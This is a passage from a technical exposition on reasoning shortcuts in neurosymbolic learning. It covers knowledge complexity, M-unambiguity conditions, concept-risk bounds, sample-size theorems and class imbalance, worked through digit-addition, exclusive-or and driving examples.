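| Exclusive-or of two uniform bits | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 100% |
| 2g₁ + g₂ on two bits | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Sum of two uniform digits | 100 | 6.7 | 93.3 | 99 | 98% |

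The last column follows from the proof. An unrestricted extractor can misread exactly those inputs whose label has several compatible vectors. In digit addition, these are all pairs except (0, 0) and (9, 9).

### How rarely tasks reach the threshold

If every label in the data is compatible with only one concept vector, the data can contain no more distinct concept vectors than there are labels, because no two vectors can share a label. Digit addition has 19 labels, but only the sums 0 and 18 come from a single pair of digits, so a training set that meets this condition could contain only pairs of 0s and pairs of 9s.

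Realistic tasks are much further from the threshold. BDD-OIA, a data set of dashcam frames on which Yang and colleagues also ran experiments, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions. The concepts allow 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million, while the actions allow at most 16. To meet the threshold, a version of this task could contain at most 16 different concept vectors.

Reaching the threshold also doesn't guarantee that the extractor has learned to detect the concepts. In the driving task, where the knowledge complexity is 1 + 6p, the threshold is reached when p = 1, so every training image shows a green light on a clear road. Label risk 0 then forces concept risk 0 on the training distribution, but an extractor that ignores the image and always reports a green light on a clear road achieves both. The counting formula includes mappings that fail outside the support. The seven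 vectors that never occur can each map to any of the eight, which gives 8⁷ = 2,097,152 fitting mappings, all but one of them shortcuts. A developer could raise the knowledge complexity in this task by discarding "stop" images, even though only those images show a red light or a pedestrian.

Adding labels brings a task closer to the threshold. In a 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained a model to predict both the sum and the product of two digits. These labels determine which digits are present but not their order. They are therefore compatible with two ordered pairs when the digits differ, as in 90 of the 100 possible pairs, and with one when the digits are equal, as in the other 10. If the digits are uniformly distributed, the average number of compatible pairs is 1.9, and the knowledge complexity is 98.1. This is still below the threshold of 99 because an unrestricted extractor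 can output the digits in the wrong order.

Using the two-digit number itself, 10g₁ + g₂, as the label does reach the threshold with full support. Each of the 100 digit pairs has its own number, so D = 99. But this label already gives both digits, so the task no longer saves any concept annotation.

### Infinite loss from rare mistakes

The infinity in the theorem comes from log loss. Under zero-one loss on whole concept vectors, the last column of the table gives the largest possible concept risk among extractors that predict every label correctly.

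The two measures can differ greatly on the same task. Suppose the label is the sum of two bits, and the bits differ in only 0.1% of pairs. The sums 0 and 2 each rule out three pairs and the sum 1 rules out two, so D = 0.999 × 3 + 0.001 × 2 = 2.999. This is below the threshold of 3, so the concept risk is unbounded in log loss. Yet an extractor that predicts every label correctly also identifies at least 99.9% of the pairs correctly. Its concept risk would reach 1 only if it gave the true pair a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, in the remaining 0.1%.

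Yang and colleagues introduced shortcut risk as a more gradual measure than the 2023 definition, under which an extractor that attains maximum likelihood either is a shortcut or is not. For extractors that are completely certain, shortcut risk is also binary. It is infinite whether the extractor misreads 0.1% of inputs or all of them.

Knowledge complexity does give a finite bound under zero-one loss. A label is ambiguous if it has at least two compatible vectors, so n_y − 1 is at least 1 for an ambiguous label and 0 for any other. The probability of an ambiguous label is therefore at most E[n_y] − 1, which equals V − 1 − D, the amount by which the task falls short of the threshold. For an extractor with label risk 0, the zero-one concept risk on whole vectors is also at most this shortfall. In the last example the shortfall is 0.001 and the bound is exact. In digit addition the shortfall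 is 5.7, so the bound is useless.

Even a task with a modest shortfall can be safer than its knowledge complexity suggests. If half of the labels in the "or" task are 0, the average number of compatible pairs is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the same as for exclusive-or. But an extractor that gets every label right can misread at most half of the inputs under "or", and all of them under exclusive-or. Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that the definition uses an expectation and ignores the variance of the data distribution.

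### A bad extractor exists, but training may not find it

The theorem concerns the worst extractor among those that yield perfect labels. The intended extractor also yields perfect labels, and the theorem does not imply that gradient descent is more likely to find one than the other. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) therefore treats the question of which solution training finds as separate, and addresses it by training models from scratch.

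For their digit experiments, Yang and colleagues built six training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with increasing proportions of sums that they classed as hard. The average number of compatible pairs ranged from 7.40 in the easiest set to 8.80 in the hardest. All six averages are above the 6.7 for uniformly distributed digits and far above 1, the value at which the theorem would not apply.

Even so, a version of abductive learning guided by a pretrained digit classifier averaged more than 98.5% accuracy on the digits in every set, although the classifier itself was only 38% accurate. DeepProbLog's average digit accuracy ranged from 2.75% to 53.22% and was highest in the third set instead of the first. The knowledge complexity of a training set is the same for both methods, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

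### The unrestricted extractor

These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because their network is a shared factorised extractor, which cannot make every swap that the proof allows.

The theorem assumes an unrestricted extractor, so it rules out a guarantee for both digit addition and exclusive-or. With uniform inputs, exclusive-or falls short of its threshold by 1, "or" by 1.5 and digit addition by 5.7. Yet exclusive-or, which has the smallest shortfall, is the only one of the three with a shortcut when the extractor is shared, meaning that one classifier reads every part of the input. Under "or", the pair (0, 0) has the label 0, which forces images of 0 to map to 0, and the pair (1, 1) has the label 1, which forces images of 1 to map to 1.

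Knowledge complexity does not capture this because it depends on the data only through the label frequencies. Suppose one training set contains only pairs of 5s, and in another every pair is a 4 followed by a 6. In both sets, the label is always 10, nine digit pairs are compatible with it, and D = 91. For a shared extractor, the first set gives the equation a(5) + a(5) = 10, so a 5 must be read as 5. The second gives a(4) + a(6) = 10, which has nine solutions.

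Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe the analysis of Yang and colleagues as a way to quantify shortcut risk under assumptions about the distribution. They ask instead whether a set of constraints determines the concept mapping uniquely. The answer differs between the two training sets because it depends on which images occur together in an equation.

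How close a real network comes to the unrestricted case depends on its design. A large network that takes in a whole photograph may come close. For BDD-OIA, however, Yang and colleagues trained only a linear layer on 2,048 features from an existing vision model, and such a layer can represent far fewer functions.

Yang and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason to restrict the extractor. In the same paper, they prove finite upper bounds on the shortcut risk for extractors with smoothed or pretrained outputs, and for abductive learning with a suitable distance function. Wang and colleagues restrict the architecture instead. By sharing one classifier across all parts of the input, they obtain a guarantee for digit addition.

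## Unambiguous inference layers

Wang and colleagues published this guarantee at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. It requires different labels only for the concept vectors that repeat one value, which in digit addition are the ten pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), …, (9, 9). The other 90 pairs may share labels freely, so a label can have more than one compatible concept vector. However, the guarantee covers only shared classifiers and training examples whose parts are independent of each other.

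### One classifier and independent parts

A training example consists of M images x₁, …, x_M, drawn independently from a single distribution over images and their true classes. Each class is one of c values. The learner is given the rule β and trains one shared classifier f. In digit addition, M = 2 and c = 10.

Both risks use zero-one loss. Because all M images have the same distribution, the concept risk is the probability that f misclassifies a random image. This loss depends only on the most probable value, so a classifier that always gives the true digit a probability of 0.4 and every other digit a lower probability has concept risk 0.

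PAC learnability requires a guarantee for every distribution of images, including distributions where some digits are rare or missing and distributions that consist of a single image.

### A distribution with a single image

Suppose the distribution always produces the same image x₀, whose true class is i. Every training example then consists of M copies of x₀ with the label β(i, …, i). If β(j, …, j) = β(i, …, i) for some j ≠ i, a classifier that classifies x₀ as j has label risk 0 and concept risk 1.

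No learning algorithm can avoid this. Take two distributions that both always produce x₀, one with the true class i and the other with the true class j. They generate identical training data, so an algorithm has no basis for classifying x₀ differently in the two cases. In at least one of them it is wrong with probability at least one half, and more examples don't help because they are all copies of the same image. The same image can be a 4 under one distribution and a 9 under the other because a learner without pretraining has only the labels to connect shapes to numbers.

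A guarantee for every distribution therefore requires a property that Wang and colleagues call M-unambiguity:

β(i, …, i) ≠ β(j, …, j) for any two different values i and j.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues call the same property k-unambiguity, with k for the number of parts. (The appendix of the original paper has a misprint in the proof of necessity. It describes a rule that fails the condition as one with β(i, …, i) ≠ β(j, …, j) for some pair of values, where the argument needs "=".)

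An M-unambiguous rule needs at least c labels, one for each repeated value. A task with full support reaches the impossibility theorem's threshold only if each of the c^M concept vectors has its own label. For two digits, the first requires at least 10 labels and the second 100.

### From label errors to concept errors

A distribution with a single image is an extreme case, but the condition it leads to is also sufficient for all other distributions. The proof bounds the concept risk by the label risk.

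Let e(i, j) be the joint probability that a random image has class i and f classifies it as j. For example, if 10% of all images are 4s and f classifies half of the 4s as 9, then e(4, 9) = 0.05.

1. The classifier misreads an image exactly when the image has some class i and f reads it as a different value j. The concept risk is therefore the sum of e(i, j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. There are N = c(c − 1) such pairs.
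2. Fix one of these pairs. Because the M images are independent, the probability that all of them have class i and f reads all of them as j is e(i, j)^M.
3. In that event the true label is β(i, …, i) and the predicted label is β(j, …, j). By M-unambiguity these differ, so the predicted label is wrong.
4. The events for different pairs (i, j) exclude each other, because the first image has only one class and f gives it only one reading. Their probabilities therefore add up, and the label risk is at least the sum of all e(i, j)^M.
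5. By the power mean inequality, the average of the M-th powers of some non-negative numbers is at least the M-th power of their average. The average of the N numbers e(i, j) is the concept risk divided by N. The sum in step 4 is therefore at least N × (concept risk / N)^M, which equals (concept risk)^M / N^(M−1).
6. Solving for the concept risk gives

concept risk ≤ (c(c − 1))^((M−1)/M) × (label risk)^(1/M).

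If the label risk is 0, the concept risk is also 0. For two digits, N = 90 and the concept risk is at most √(90 × label risk). A label risk of 0.01% allows a concept risk of up to 9.5%, and a label risk of 1% allows up to 95%.

Wang and colleagues give the same inequality in their appendix, then simplify it by rounding c(c − 1) up to c². For two digits, the simplified bound is 10 times the square root of the label risk, which gives 10% and 100% for the same two label errors. In the main text, they state only that the concept risk is at most of the order of (label risk)^(1/M), without showing how large the factor is.

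The bound weakens quickly as the number of digits in an example grows.

| Digits per example | Label risk that guarantees a concept risk of at most 10% | Label risk above which the bound exceeds 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

### How pessimistic the bound is

For most classifiers and rules, the label risk is much higher than the lower bound in the proof, which counts only the examples in which every image has the same error. For example, the classifier that swaps 4 and 5 and reads all other digits correctly has e(4, 5) = e(5, 4) = 0.1 on uniform digits, so step 4 gives a label risk of at least 0.01 + 0.01 = 2%. The true label risk is 34%, because the sum is also wrong whenever a 4 or a 5 appears beside one of the other eight digits.

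Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums of several digits. With known weights, the classifiers read more than 98% of digits correctly even when each sum combined ten of them. For M = 10, the bound would guarantee a concept risk of 2% only at a label risk of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, which no experiment could measure, so the theorem does not explain these results. Sums are also 1-unambiguous, meaning that changing the value of one particular part always changes the label. The paper proves a better bound for rules that have both properties.

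However, no better bound holds for all M-unambiguous rules. In the sum of two uniform bits, the classifier that swaps 0 and 1 gets the sum wrong exactly when the bits are equal, so its label risk is 0.5. With N = 2, the bound is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, which equals the classifier's concept risk.

The root in the bound is also unavoidable when the errors are small. Suppose every image shows a 1, the label is the "or" of the bits, and the classifier misreads 10% of the images as 0. With two images per example, the predicted label is wrong only if the classifier misreads both, which happens in 1% of examples. With ten images per example, even a classifier that misreads half of all images predicts the wrong label only once in 1,024 examples, so a label accuracy of 99.9% does not show that the classifier reads bits better than chance.

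### Rules that pass and rules that fail

To test a rule, one applies it to M copies of each value and checks whether any label repeats. Wang and colleagues do this for sums, products and exclusive-or. The other results in the table follow from the definition in the same way.

| Rule | Label when every part has the value i | M-unambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of M digits | M × i | Yes |
| Product of M digits | i^M | Yes |
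| "Or" of two bits | i | Yes |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 | No |
| Exclusive-or of three bits | i | Yes |
| Last digit of the sum of two digits | Last digit of 2i | No |
| Absolute difference of two digits | 0 | No |
| Whether the first digit is larger than the second | "No" | No |

The product is M-unambiguous for non-negative values because different values have different M-th powers. With the values −1 and 1, it would fail for M = 2, since both squares are 1. M-unambiguity therefore depends on both the rule and the set of concept values. Exclusive-or is the product over −1 and 1 in another notation. If −1 stands for the bit 1 and 1 for the bit 0, two equal bits have the product 1 and two unequal bits have the product −1.

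Some of the failing rules have shortcuts even when every pair of digits occurs in training. The last digit of a sum stays the same if the classifier reads digits 0 to 4 as five higher and digits 5 to 9 as five lower, because the two changes either cancel or add up to 10 or −10. Absolute differences stay the same if the classifier reads every digit i as 9 − i. Both classifiers misread every image and still predict every label correctly.

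The comparison in the last row fails the condition. Two equal digits always have the label "no", so if the distribution contains only one image, the labels give no information about which digit it shows. But if all pairs of the ten digits occur, a classifier that gets every comparison right must keep the digits in order, and with only ten values it can do this only by reading each digit correctly. Failing the condition therefore rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but a particular distribution may still have no shortcuts. Determining whether it does requires a condition on the data as well as the rule.

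*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025), which restates the theorem, points out that individual training runs can avoid shortcuts even without a worst-case guarantee. It connects this to experiments whose results fall into two groups depending on the random seed. With exclusive-or on uniform bits, for instance, the intended classifier and the swapped one fit the labels equally well, so one run may end near the first and another near the second.

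### The driving rule is also an "or"

In the driving task, the vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule is an "or", which passes the unambiguity test, but the guarantee does not apply because the two concepts are different properties of one scene. The task has shortcuts even when every combination of concepts occurs.

A classifier that reads two images of bits decides whether each image shows a 1. In the driving task, the extractor must decide whether a single photograph shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light. A classifier that returns one value per image would give the same answer to both questions, so the extractor needs one output for pedestrians and another for red lights, and each output can be wrong in its own way.

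If a shared classifier reads 1 as 0, it eventually predicts a wrong label, because the error sometimes affects both images of a pair (1, 1), making the predicted "or" 0. The equivalent error in the driving task is missing both the pedestrian and the red light in a scene that contains both. The shortcut described earlier never makes this error, because its red-light output makes up for every pedestrian that the other output misses. A shared classifier cannot compensate this way, since it would have to read the same image differently depending on its position in the pair.

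The driving task also violates the assumption that parts are drawn independently from one distribution, since both concepts come from the same photograph and pedestrians may be more common than red lights. But the same shortcut would fit every label even if pedestrians and red lights occurred independently and equally often.

An engineer could make the task fit the theorem by cutting each photograph into regions and applying one classifier to all of them. The classifier would return 1 for a region that contains a reason to stop, and the rule would be the "or" over all regions. The guarantee would hold if the regions were independent draws from one distribution. However, the classifier would learn only the concept "reason to stop". It would not distinguish pedestrians from red lights, as the ambulance requires. For tasks with several classifiers, Wang and colleagues use a different condition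 and an additional assumption.

### Why digit addition has shortcuts in some papers

The literature seems to disagree about digit addition. The overview by Marconato and colleagues itself gives an example of digit addition with shortcuts and later says that the full task has none, in both cases for an extractor that reads each image separately. The two statements are compatible because they concern different training distributions. (The impossibility theorem also covers digit addition, but it concerns unrestricted extractors.)

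If the two images in a pair are sampled independently, a digit that makes up a share p of all images is paired with itself with probability p², so every digit that occurs will form such pairs. With uniform digits, 1% of pairs are two 5s. These pairs have the label 10, so, as in the earlier training set of 5s, a classifier that reads all 5s alike can match the label only by reading them as 5. The same holds for every other digit that occurs.

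The training set with shortcuts contains a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, but no pair of equal digits. Independent sampling could not produce this distribution, because it would also yield pairs of 4s and pairs of 5s. The 16 digit pairs that Marconato and colleagues selected for their 2023 experiment leave 35 shortcuts because none of them has two equal digits either.

Independence alone is not enough if the positions have different distributions. Suppose the first image shows a digit from 0 to 4 and the second a digit from 5 to 9, drawn independently. Because no digit appears in both positions, a shared classifier can add a number t to all low digits and subtract it from all high digits without changing any sum. The readings stay between 0 and 9 for t = 1 to 5, which gives five shortcuts.

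Equal digits are not enough either, because f might read two images of the same digit differently. If people write 5 in two styles and every pair of 5s in the training set contains one of each, a classifier could read one style as 4 and the other as 6, and the sum would still be 10. Under independent sampling, some pairs contain the same style twice, and the predicted sum is then 8 or 12. If the digits are uniform and the styles equally common, e(5, 4) = e(5, 6) = 0.05, and step 4 of the proof gives 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.5%. This is exactly the share of all pairs that contain two 5s in the same style.

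The guarantee weakens gradually if the training data contain fewer pairs of equal values than independent sampling would produce. Suppose that every combination of images with equal classes occurs at least κ times as often as it would under independent sampling, for some κ between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the label risk in step 4 then shrinks by the factor κ. For M = 2 the result is

concept risk ≤ √(c(c − 1) × label risk / κ),

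where the concept risk refers to the independent distribution. With two digits, κ = 0.1 and a label error of 0.01%, the bound rises from 9.5% to 30%.

This explains the earlier example of a two-bit sum in which the bits differ in 99% of pairs. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 0.5% of the data, compared with 25% for independent uniform bits, so κ = 0.02. The classifier that swaps 0 and 1 has a label risk of 0.01, so the bound is √(2 × 0.01 / 0.02) = 1. A bound of 1 does not rule out misreading every bit, which this classifier does. With independent uniform bits, the swap would have produced a label error of 50% instead of 1%, which a developer would almost certainly notice.

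### The link to partial-label learning

Wang and colleagues present M-unambiguity as an extension of a condition from partial-label learning. There, each training example is a single input with a set of candidate labels, one of which is correct. For example, a news photograph may show one face while its caption names two people, Anna and Ben. The face belongs to one of them, but the training data doesn't specify which.

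The ambiguity degree γ measures how persistently a wrong candidate accompanies the right one. For each input and each wrong label, take the probability that the wrong label is among the candidates. The ambiguity degree is the largest of these probabilities, and the small ambiguity degree condition, which Wang and colleagues take from a 2014 paper by Liu and Dietterich, is γ < 1. If the captions of all of Anna's photographs also name Ben, then γ = 1, and a classifier that calls Anna "Ben" never contradicts a caption. If only three quarters of them do and no other name appears more persistently, then γ = 0.75. Every misreading then has a chance of at least 25% of falling outside the candidate set, so

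concept risk ≤ label risk / (1 − γ).

Here the label risk is the probability that the prediction is not among the candidates. A label risk of 1% therefore allows a concept risk of at most 4%.

Digit addition can be described in the same terms if each pair of images is treated as one input and its candidates are all digit pairs with the right sum. For images of a 0 and a 1, the candidates are always (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the wrong pair always appears with the right one and γ = 1. The same happens under any fixed rule that gives two concept vectors the same label, because the candidates for a given vector never vary. The classical guarantee therefore does not cover such rules.

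The M-ambiguity degree extends the ordinary ambiguity degree by counting only candidates that repeat one value. It is the largest probability, over all pairs i ≠ j, that (j, …, j) is a candidate when the truth is (i, …, i). For a fixed rule and a distribution in which all values occur, it is 0 if the rule is M-unambiguous and 1 if it is not. When M = 1, every concept vector has a single value, so the definition reduces to the ordinary ambiguity degree.

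Intermediate values arise when the labels are partly random. Suppose that a random quarter of the examples in digit addition have the exact sum as their label, while the rest say only whether the sum is even or odd. Any two equal digits have an even sum, so (3, 3) is a candidate for a pair of 5s in three quarters of cases, and the M-ambiguity degree is 0.75. In step 3 of the proof, a shared error now produces a wrong label with probability at least 1 − γ instead of with certainty. The remaining steps give

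concept risk ≤ (N^(M−1) × label risk / (1 − γ))^(1/M).

At a label risk of 0.01%, the bound in this example is 19%. Wang and colleagues state a looser version that puts the factor 1/(1 − γ) outside the root and replaces c(c − 1) with c². Their version gives 40%.

Other work on weak labels relies on a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each label given the class of one part. If this matrix is invertible and the learner knows it, the learner can estimate the concept risk from labels alone. Wang and colleagues show that neither this condition nor M-unambiguity implies the other. In one of their examples, each of three images has one of three equally likely values, and the label amounts to (g₂ + g₃ − g₁) mod 3. Knowing the class of any single image leaves all three labels equally likely, so the matrix is not invertible. But the rule is M-unambiguous, because when all three images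 have the same value i, the result is i mod 3, which differs for each of the three values.

Their opposite example is a rule that reports whether two values are equal, which is exclusive-or with the labels reversed. If one value appears in 10% of images and the other in 90%, an image of the rare value matches its partner in 10% of pairs, and an image of the common value does so in 90%. The matrix is invertible, and a learner given these frequencies can identify which images show the rare value. A learner that only minimises label error does not use the frequencies, and a classifier that swaps the two values still fits every label.

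## The number of examples needed

Wang and colleagues combine their risk bound for M-unambiguous rules with a standard result on sample sizes to derive a number of training examples that suffices for every distribution of images.

### The theorem for M-unambiguous rules

The theorem applies if the rule is M-unambiguous, the family of classifiers has a finite Natarajan dimension d, and at least one classifier in the family predicts every label correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that fits all m training labels then has a concept risk below ε, provided that

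m ≥ C × (c^(2M−2) / ε^M) × [d log(6cMd) × log(c^(2M−2) / ε^M) + log(1/δ)],

where C is a constant that does not depend on the task.

The factor c^(2M−2) / ε^M comes from the simplified risk bound, which guarantees a concept risk of ε only when the label risk is at most t = ε^M / c^(2M−2). The factor is equal to 1/t. A classifier with label risk t makes about one mistake in every 1/t examples, so a much smaller sample may contain none of its mistakes.

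The factor d log(6cMd) appears because the sample must rule out every bad classifier in the family, and a richer family contains more of them. Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra examples, since lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only 3.9 to the bracket.

For ten digits and a concept risk of 5%, the leading factor c^(2M−2) / ε^M is 40,000 when M = 2. Each further image multiplies it by c²/ε = 2,000, which gives 80 million for M = 3 and 1.6 × 10¹¹ for M = 4. With d = 1,000, M = 2 and δ = 5%, the bracketed factor is about 124,000, so the theorem requires about 5 billion × C pairs, while MNIST has 60,000 training images.

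### Rules that reveal a single mistake

The power M in ε^M arises because the proof counts only the examples in which the classifier makes the same mistake on all M images. In a sum, one misread digit is enough to change the label. Wang and colleagues call a rule 1-unambiguous if it has a fixed position where changing the value always changes the label, whatever the other positions contain. Every position in a sum has this property.

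Under such a rule, the label is wrong whenever the classifier misreads the image at that position and reads the other M − 1 images correctly. Writing R for the concept risk, independence gives

label risk ≥ R × (1 − R)^(M−1).

When R is small, the right-hand side is close to R, so the concept risk can hardly exceed the label risk. But the right-hand side is also small when R is close to 1, so 1-unambiguity alone does not exclude a classifier that misreads almost everything. Exclusive-or is 1-unambiguous, since flipping either bit changes the label, and yet swapping 0 and 1 gives R = 1 with no wrong labels. M-unambiguity excludes this case. For rules with both properties, Wang and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of examples is

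m ≥ C × (1/ε) × [d log(6cMd) × log(2/ε) + log(1/δ)].

At a concept risk of 5%, the leading factor is now 20 for any M. However, the theorem holds only for ε "sufficiently close to 0", and the proof in the appendix requires ε ≤ 1 / ((2M)^M × c^(2M−2)). This limit is 1/1,600, or about 0.06%, for two digits and 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for four, so the proof does not cover a target of 5%.

### Why multiplication can need far more

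Multiplication is M-unambiguous but not 1-unambiguous, because when one factor is 0, changing the others doesn't change the product. Wang and colleagues give the example of 0 × 1 × 1 and 0 × 1 × 2, which are both 0.

This can make the power M unavoidable for any learning algorithm. Suppose just over 5% of images show an unfamiliar symbol, which is either a 3 or a 7, and all other images show a 0. The product of four digits is nonzero only if all four images show the symbol, which happens about once in 160,000 examples. Until such an example appears, every label is 0, so the data are the same whether the symbol means 3 or 7. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives a concept risk above 5%.

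A learner that has seen no nonzero product must guess, and half of its guesses will be wrong. To keep the chance of failure at 5%, it therefore needs at least a 90% chance of seeing a nonzero product. That takes about 370,000 examples with four digits and about 920 with two. The number grows as 1/ε^M, as in the theorem. The four-digit figure is far below 1.6 × 10¹¹, so this example does not show that the factor c^(2M−2) is necessary.

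Multiplication is much easier when zeros are rarer. With four uniformly distributed digits, a single misread digit changes the product whenever the other three are all nonzero, which happens in 73% of examples. If the images never show a 0, multiplication becomes 1-unambiguous. He and Li also establish a sample complexity for tasks whose constraints have a unique solution.

Wang and colleagues also define intermediate conditions. A rule is I-unambiguous if it has a fixed set of I positions such that, whenever they all contain the same value, replacing it in all of them with another value changes the label, whatever the remaining positions contain. 1-unambiguity and M-unambiguity are the cases I = 1 and I = M. If a rule is both I- and M-unambiguous, the concept risk is at most of the order of (label risk)^(1/I). The leading factor in the number of examples then becomes c^(2I−2) / ε^I for small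 enough ε.

The sum of two products, g₁g₂ + g₃g₄, is 2-unambiguous. If g₁ and g₂ are equal, changing both to another common value changes their product. Since g₃g₄ stays the same, the sum changes too. Changing g₁ alone has no effect when g₂ is 0, so the rule is not 1-unambiguous.

| Rule on four digits | Smallest I | Leading factor | Value for ten digits and ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ | 1 | 1/ε | 20 |
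| g₁g₂ + g₃g₄ | 2 | c²/ε² | 40,000 |
| g₁g₂g₃g₄ | 4 | c⁶/ε⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

The values in the first two rows are only indicative, because 5% is outside the range that the proof covers.

### Addition at realistic error rates

For addition, a direct argument works even when errors are not tiny. Let D be the digit the classifier predicts for an image minus the true digit, and let L be the label risk.

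1. Fix the readings of all images but one. The predicted sum is correct only if D takes one particular value on the remaining image. The probability of a correct sum, 1 − L, is therefore at most the probability of the most common value of D.
2. If the most common value of D is 0, the classifier reads at least a share 1 − L of images correctly, so R ≤ L.
3. If the most common value is some other number d, all M images have this error at once with probability at least (1 − L)^M. The sum is then wrong by M × d, so L ≥ (1 − L)^M.

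Whenever the label risk L satisfies L < (1 − L)^M, the third case is impossible and the concept risk is at most L. This holds for label risks up to 38% with two digits, 27% with four and 16% with ten. When 1% of sums of two digits are wrong, the general bound for M-unambiguous rules limits the concept risk only to 95%, while this argument limits it to 1%.

The leading factor of 1/ε therefore also applies to addition at ε = 5%. With d = 1,000 and two digits, the number of examples falls from about 5 billion to about 860,000, again times C.

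The argument also covers weighted sums with known positive weights. On this task, Wang and colleagues report more than 98% digit accuracy with ten digits per example. For an error ε of 2%, the leading factor in their theorem for M-unambiguous rules is about 10³⁵, while 1/ε is 50. They do not give the number of training examples used to reach this accuracy, but in the harder task with unknown weights, several systems reached 96% or more after training on 4,000 pairs.

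Even 860,000 is far more than 4,000. Part of the remaining gap comes from the dimension d, because the theorem must hold for every classifier that fits the sample, including those that gradient descent is unlikely to find.

### Training with the k most probable concept vectors

These theorems assume a learner that minimises the number of wrong labels. Finding that minimum is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number directly, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged. Neuro-symbolic systems therefore minimise a smooth substitute such as the semantic loss.

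Adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors that give the correct label can take too long, so some systems, including the neuro-symbolic programming language Scallop, keep only the k most probable vectors. In the earlier example with the label 8, the loss is 0.87 for k = 1, which keeps only (3, 5), and 0.62 for k = 2, which also keeps (2, 6).

For rules that are both 1- and M-unambiguous, Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

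concept risk ≤ Φ((k + 1) × [average top-k loss + 2√(2k) × M^(3/2) × ℜ + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)]).

The average is over the m training examples. ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the family of classifiers, which measures how closely their outputs can match random plus and minus signs on Mm images. ℜ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Φ is an increasing function that converts label risk into concept risk, and Φ(t)/t approaches 1 as t approaches 0. For addition, the direct argument allows replacing Φ(t) with t when t is below the thresholds given there.

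The factor k + 1 converts the top-k loss into a bound on the number of wrong labels. If the predicted label is wrong, the network's most probable concept vector is not among the k vectors kept, and it is at least as probable as each of them. The k vectors therefore have a total probability of at most k/(k + 1), so the loss on that example is at least 1/(k + 1). With k = 1, the label can be wrong only if the vector kept has probability at most one half. With k = 9, the label can be wrong even when the nine vectors have a total probability of 0.9.

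Wang and colleagues describe the choice of k as a trade-off, because a larger k lowers the training loss but raises the complexity term. Going from k = 1 to k = 4 multiplies the complexity term by 5 once the factor k + 1 is included. Offsetting this increase takes about 25 times as many examples if ℜ shrinks as 1/√m. For δ = 5%, reducing the last term alone to 5% takes about 2,400 examples with k = 1 and 15,000 with k = 4.

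The benefit disappears if training succeeds completely. A network that puts all its probability on one vector with the correct label has zero loss for every k, and the bound is then lowest at k = 1. The bound does not cover whether training reaches such a network, or how k affects this. With k = 1, each update reinforces the consistent vector to which the network already assigns the highest probability, even if that vector is wrong. In the experiments with unknown weights and no pretraining, Scallop's digit accuracy on sums of three digits rose from 21% with k = 1 to 53% with k = 4.

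### Why some digits take longer to learn

These bounds all apply to the average error over all images, which can be small even when the error on one digit is large. The same three researchers later bounded the error on each class separately in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2024). The final version is *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025).

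For two images, let r_i be the share of images with class i, and let H(i, i′) be the probability that the classifier reads an image of class i as i′. Independence gives

label risk = Σ r_i × r_j × H(i, i′) × H(j, j′), summed over all i, j, i′, j′ with β(i, j) ≠ β(i′, j′).

The bound for a class is the largest error on that class that any table H can have at a given label risk, where H has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1. It does not require M-unambiguity. For M-unambiguous rules, dropping the two conditions on H and keeping only part of the sum recovers the earlier bound on the overall concept risk, so the new method is at least as tight.

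Wang and colleagues apply it to a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. If the digits are uniformly distributed, 0 has the weakest guarantee and 9 the strongest. A classifier that reads every 0 as 1 gives a wrong label only for two 0s, which make up 1% of pairs. A classifier that reads some 9s as 8s reaches the same 1% label error when it misreads about 5.5% of them, because almost any pair with a misread 9 gets the wrong label. When the researchers trained a classifier on this task, 0 was indeed the hardest digit to learn.

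The order changes with the distribution. If all ten labels are equally common, two 0s must make up 10% of pairs, so 32% of images show a 0 and only 5% show a 9. The digit 0 then has the strongest guarantee.

| Distribution | Wrong labels if the classifier reads half of the 0s as 1 | Wrong labels if it reads half of the 9s as 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform digits | 0.75% | 9.25% |
| Uniform labels | 7.5% | 4.9% |

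Even when all digits are equally common in the training images, the labels can therefore provide more information about some digits than others. In ordinary supervised learning, equally common classes receive equally many labels, but here the rule can still give the correct label when a digit is misclassified, and this can happen more often for some digits than others.

The imbalance grows with the number of images. When the label is the largest of M uniform digits, reading every 0 as 1 changes the label only if all M digits are 0. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,000 examples with M = 3, 4 and 5, first with the semantic loss alone and then with an added constraint on how often the classifier predicts each digit. They estimate the digit frequencies from the labels. With two images, for instance, the label is 0 only when both digits are 0, so the square root of the share of examples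 labelled 0 estimates the share of digits that are 0.

| M | Chance that 3,000 examples include no label 0 | Digit accuracy with semantic loss | Digit accuracy with the frequency constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 96% |
| 4 | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% | 60% |

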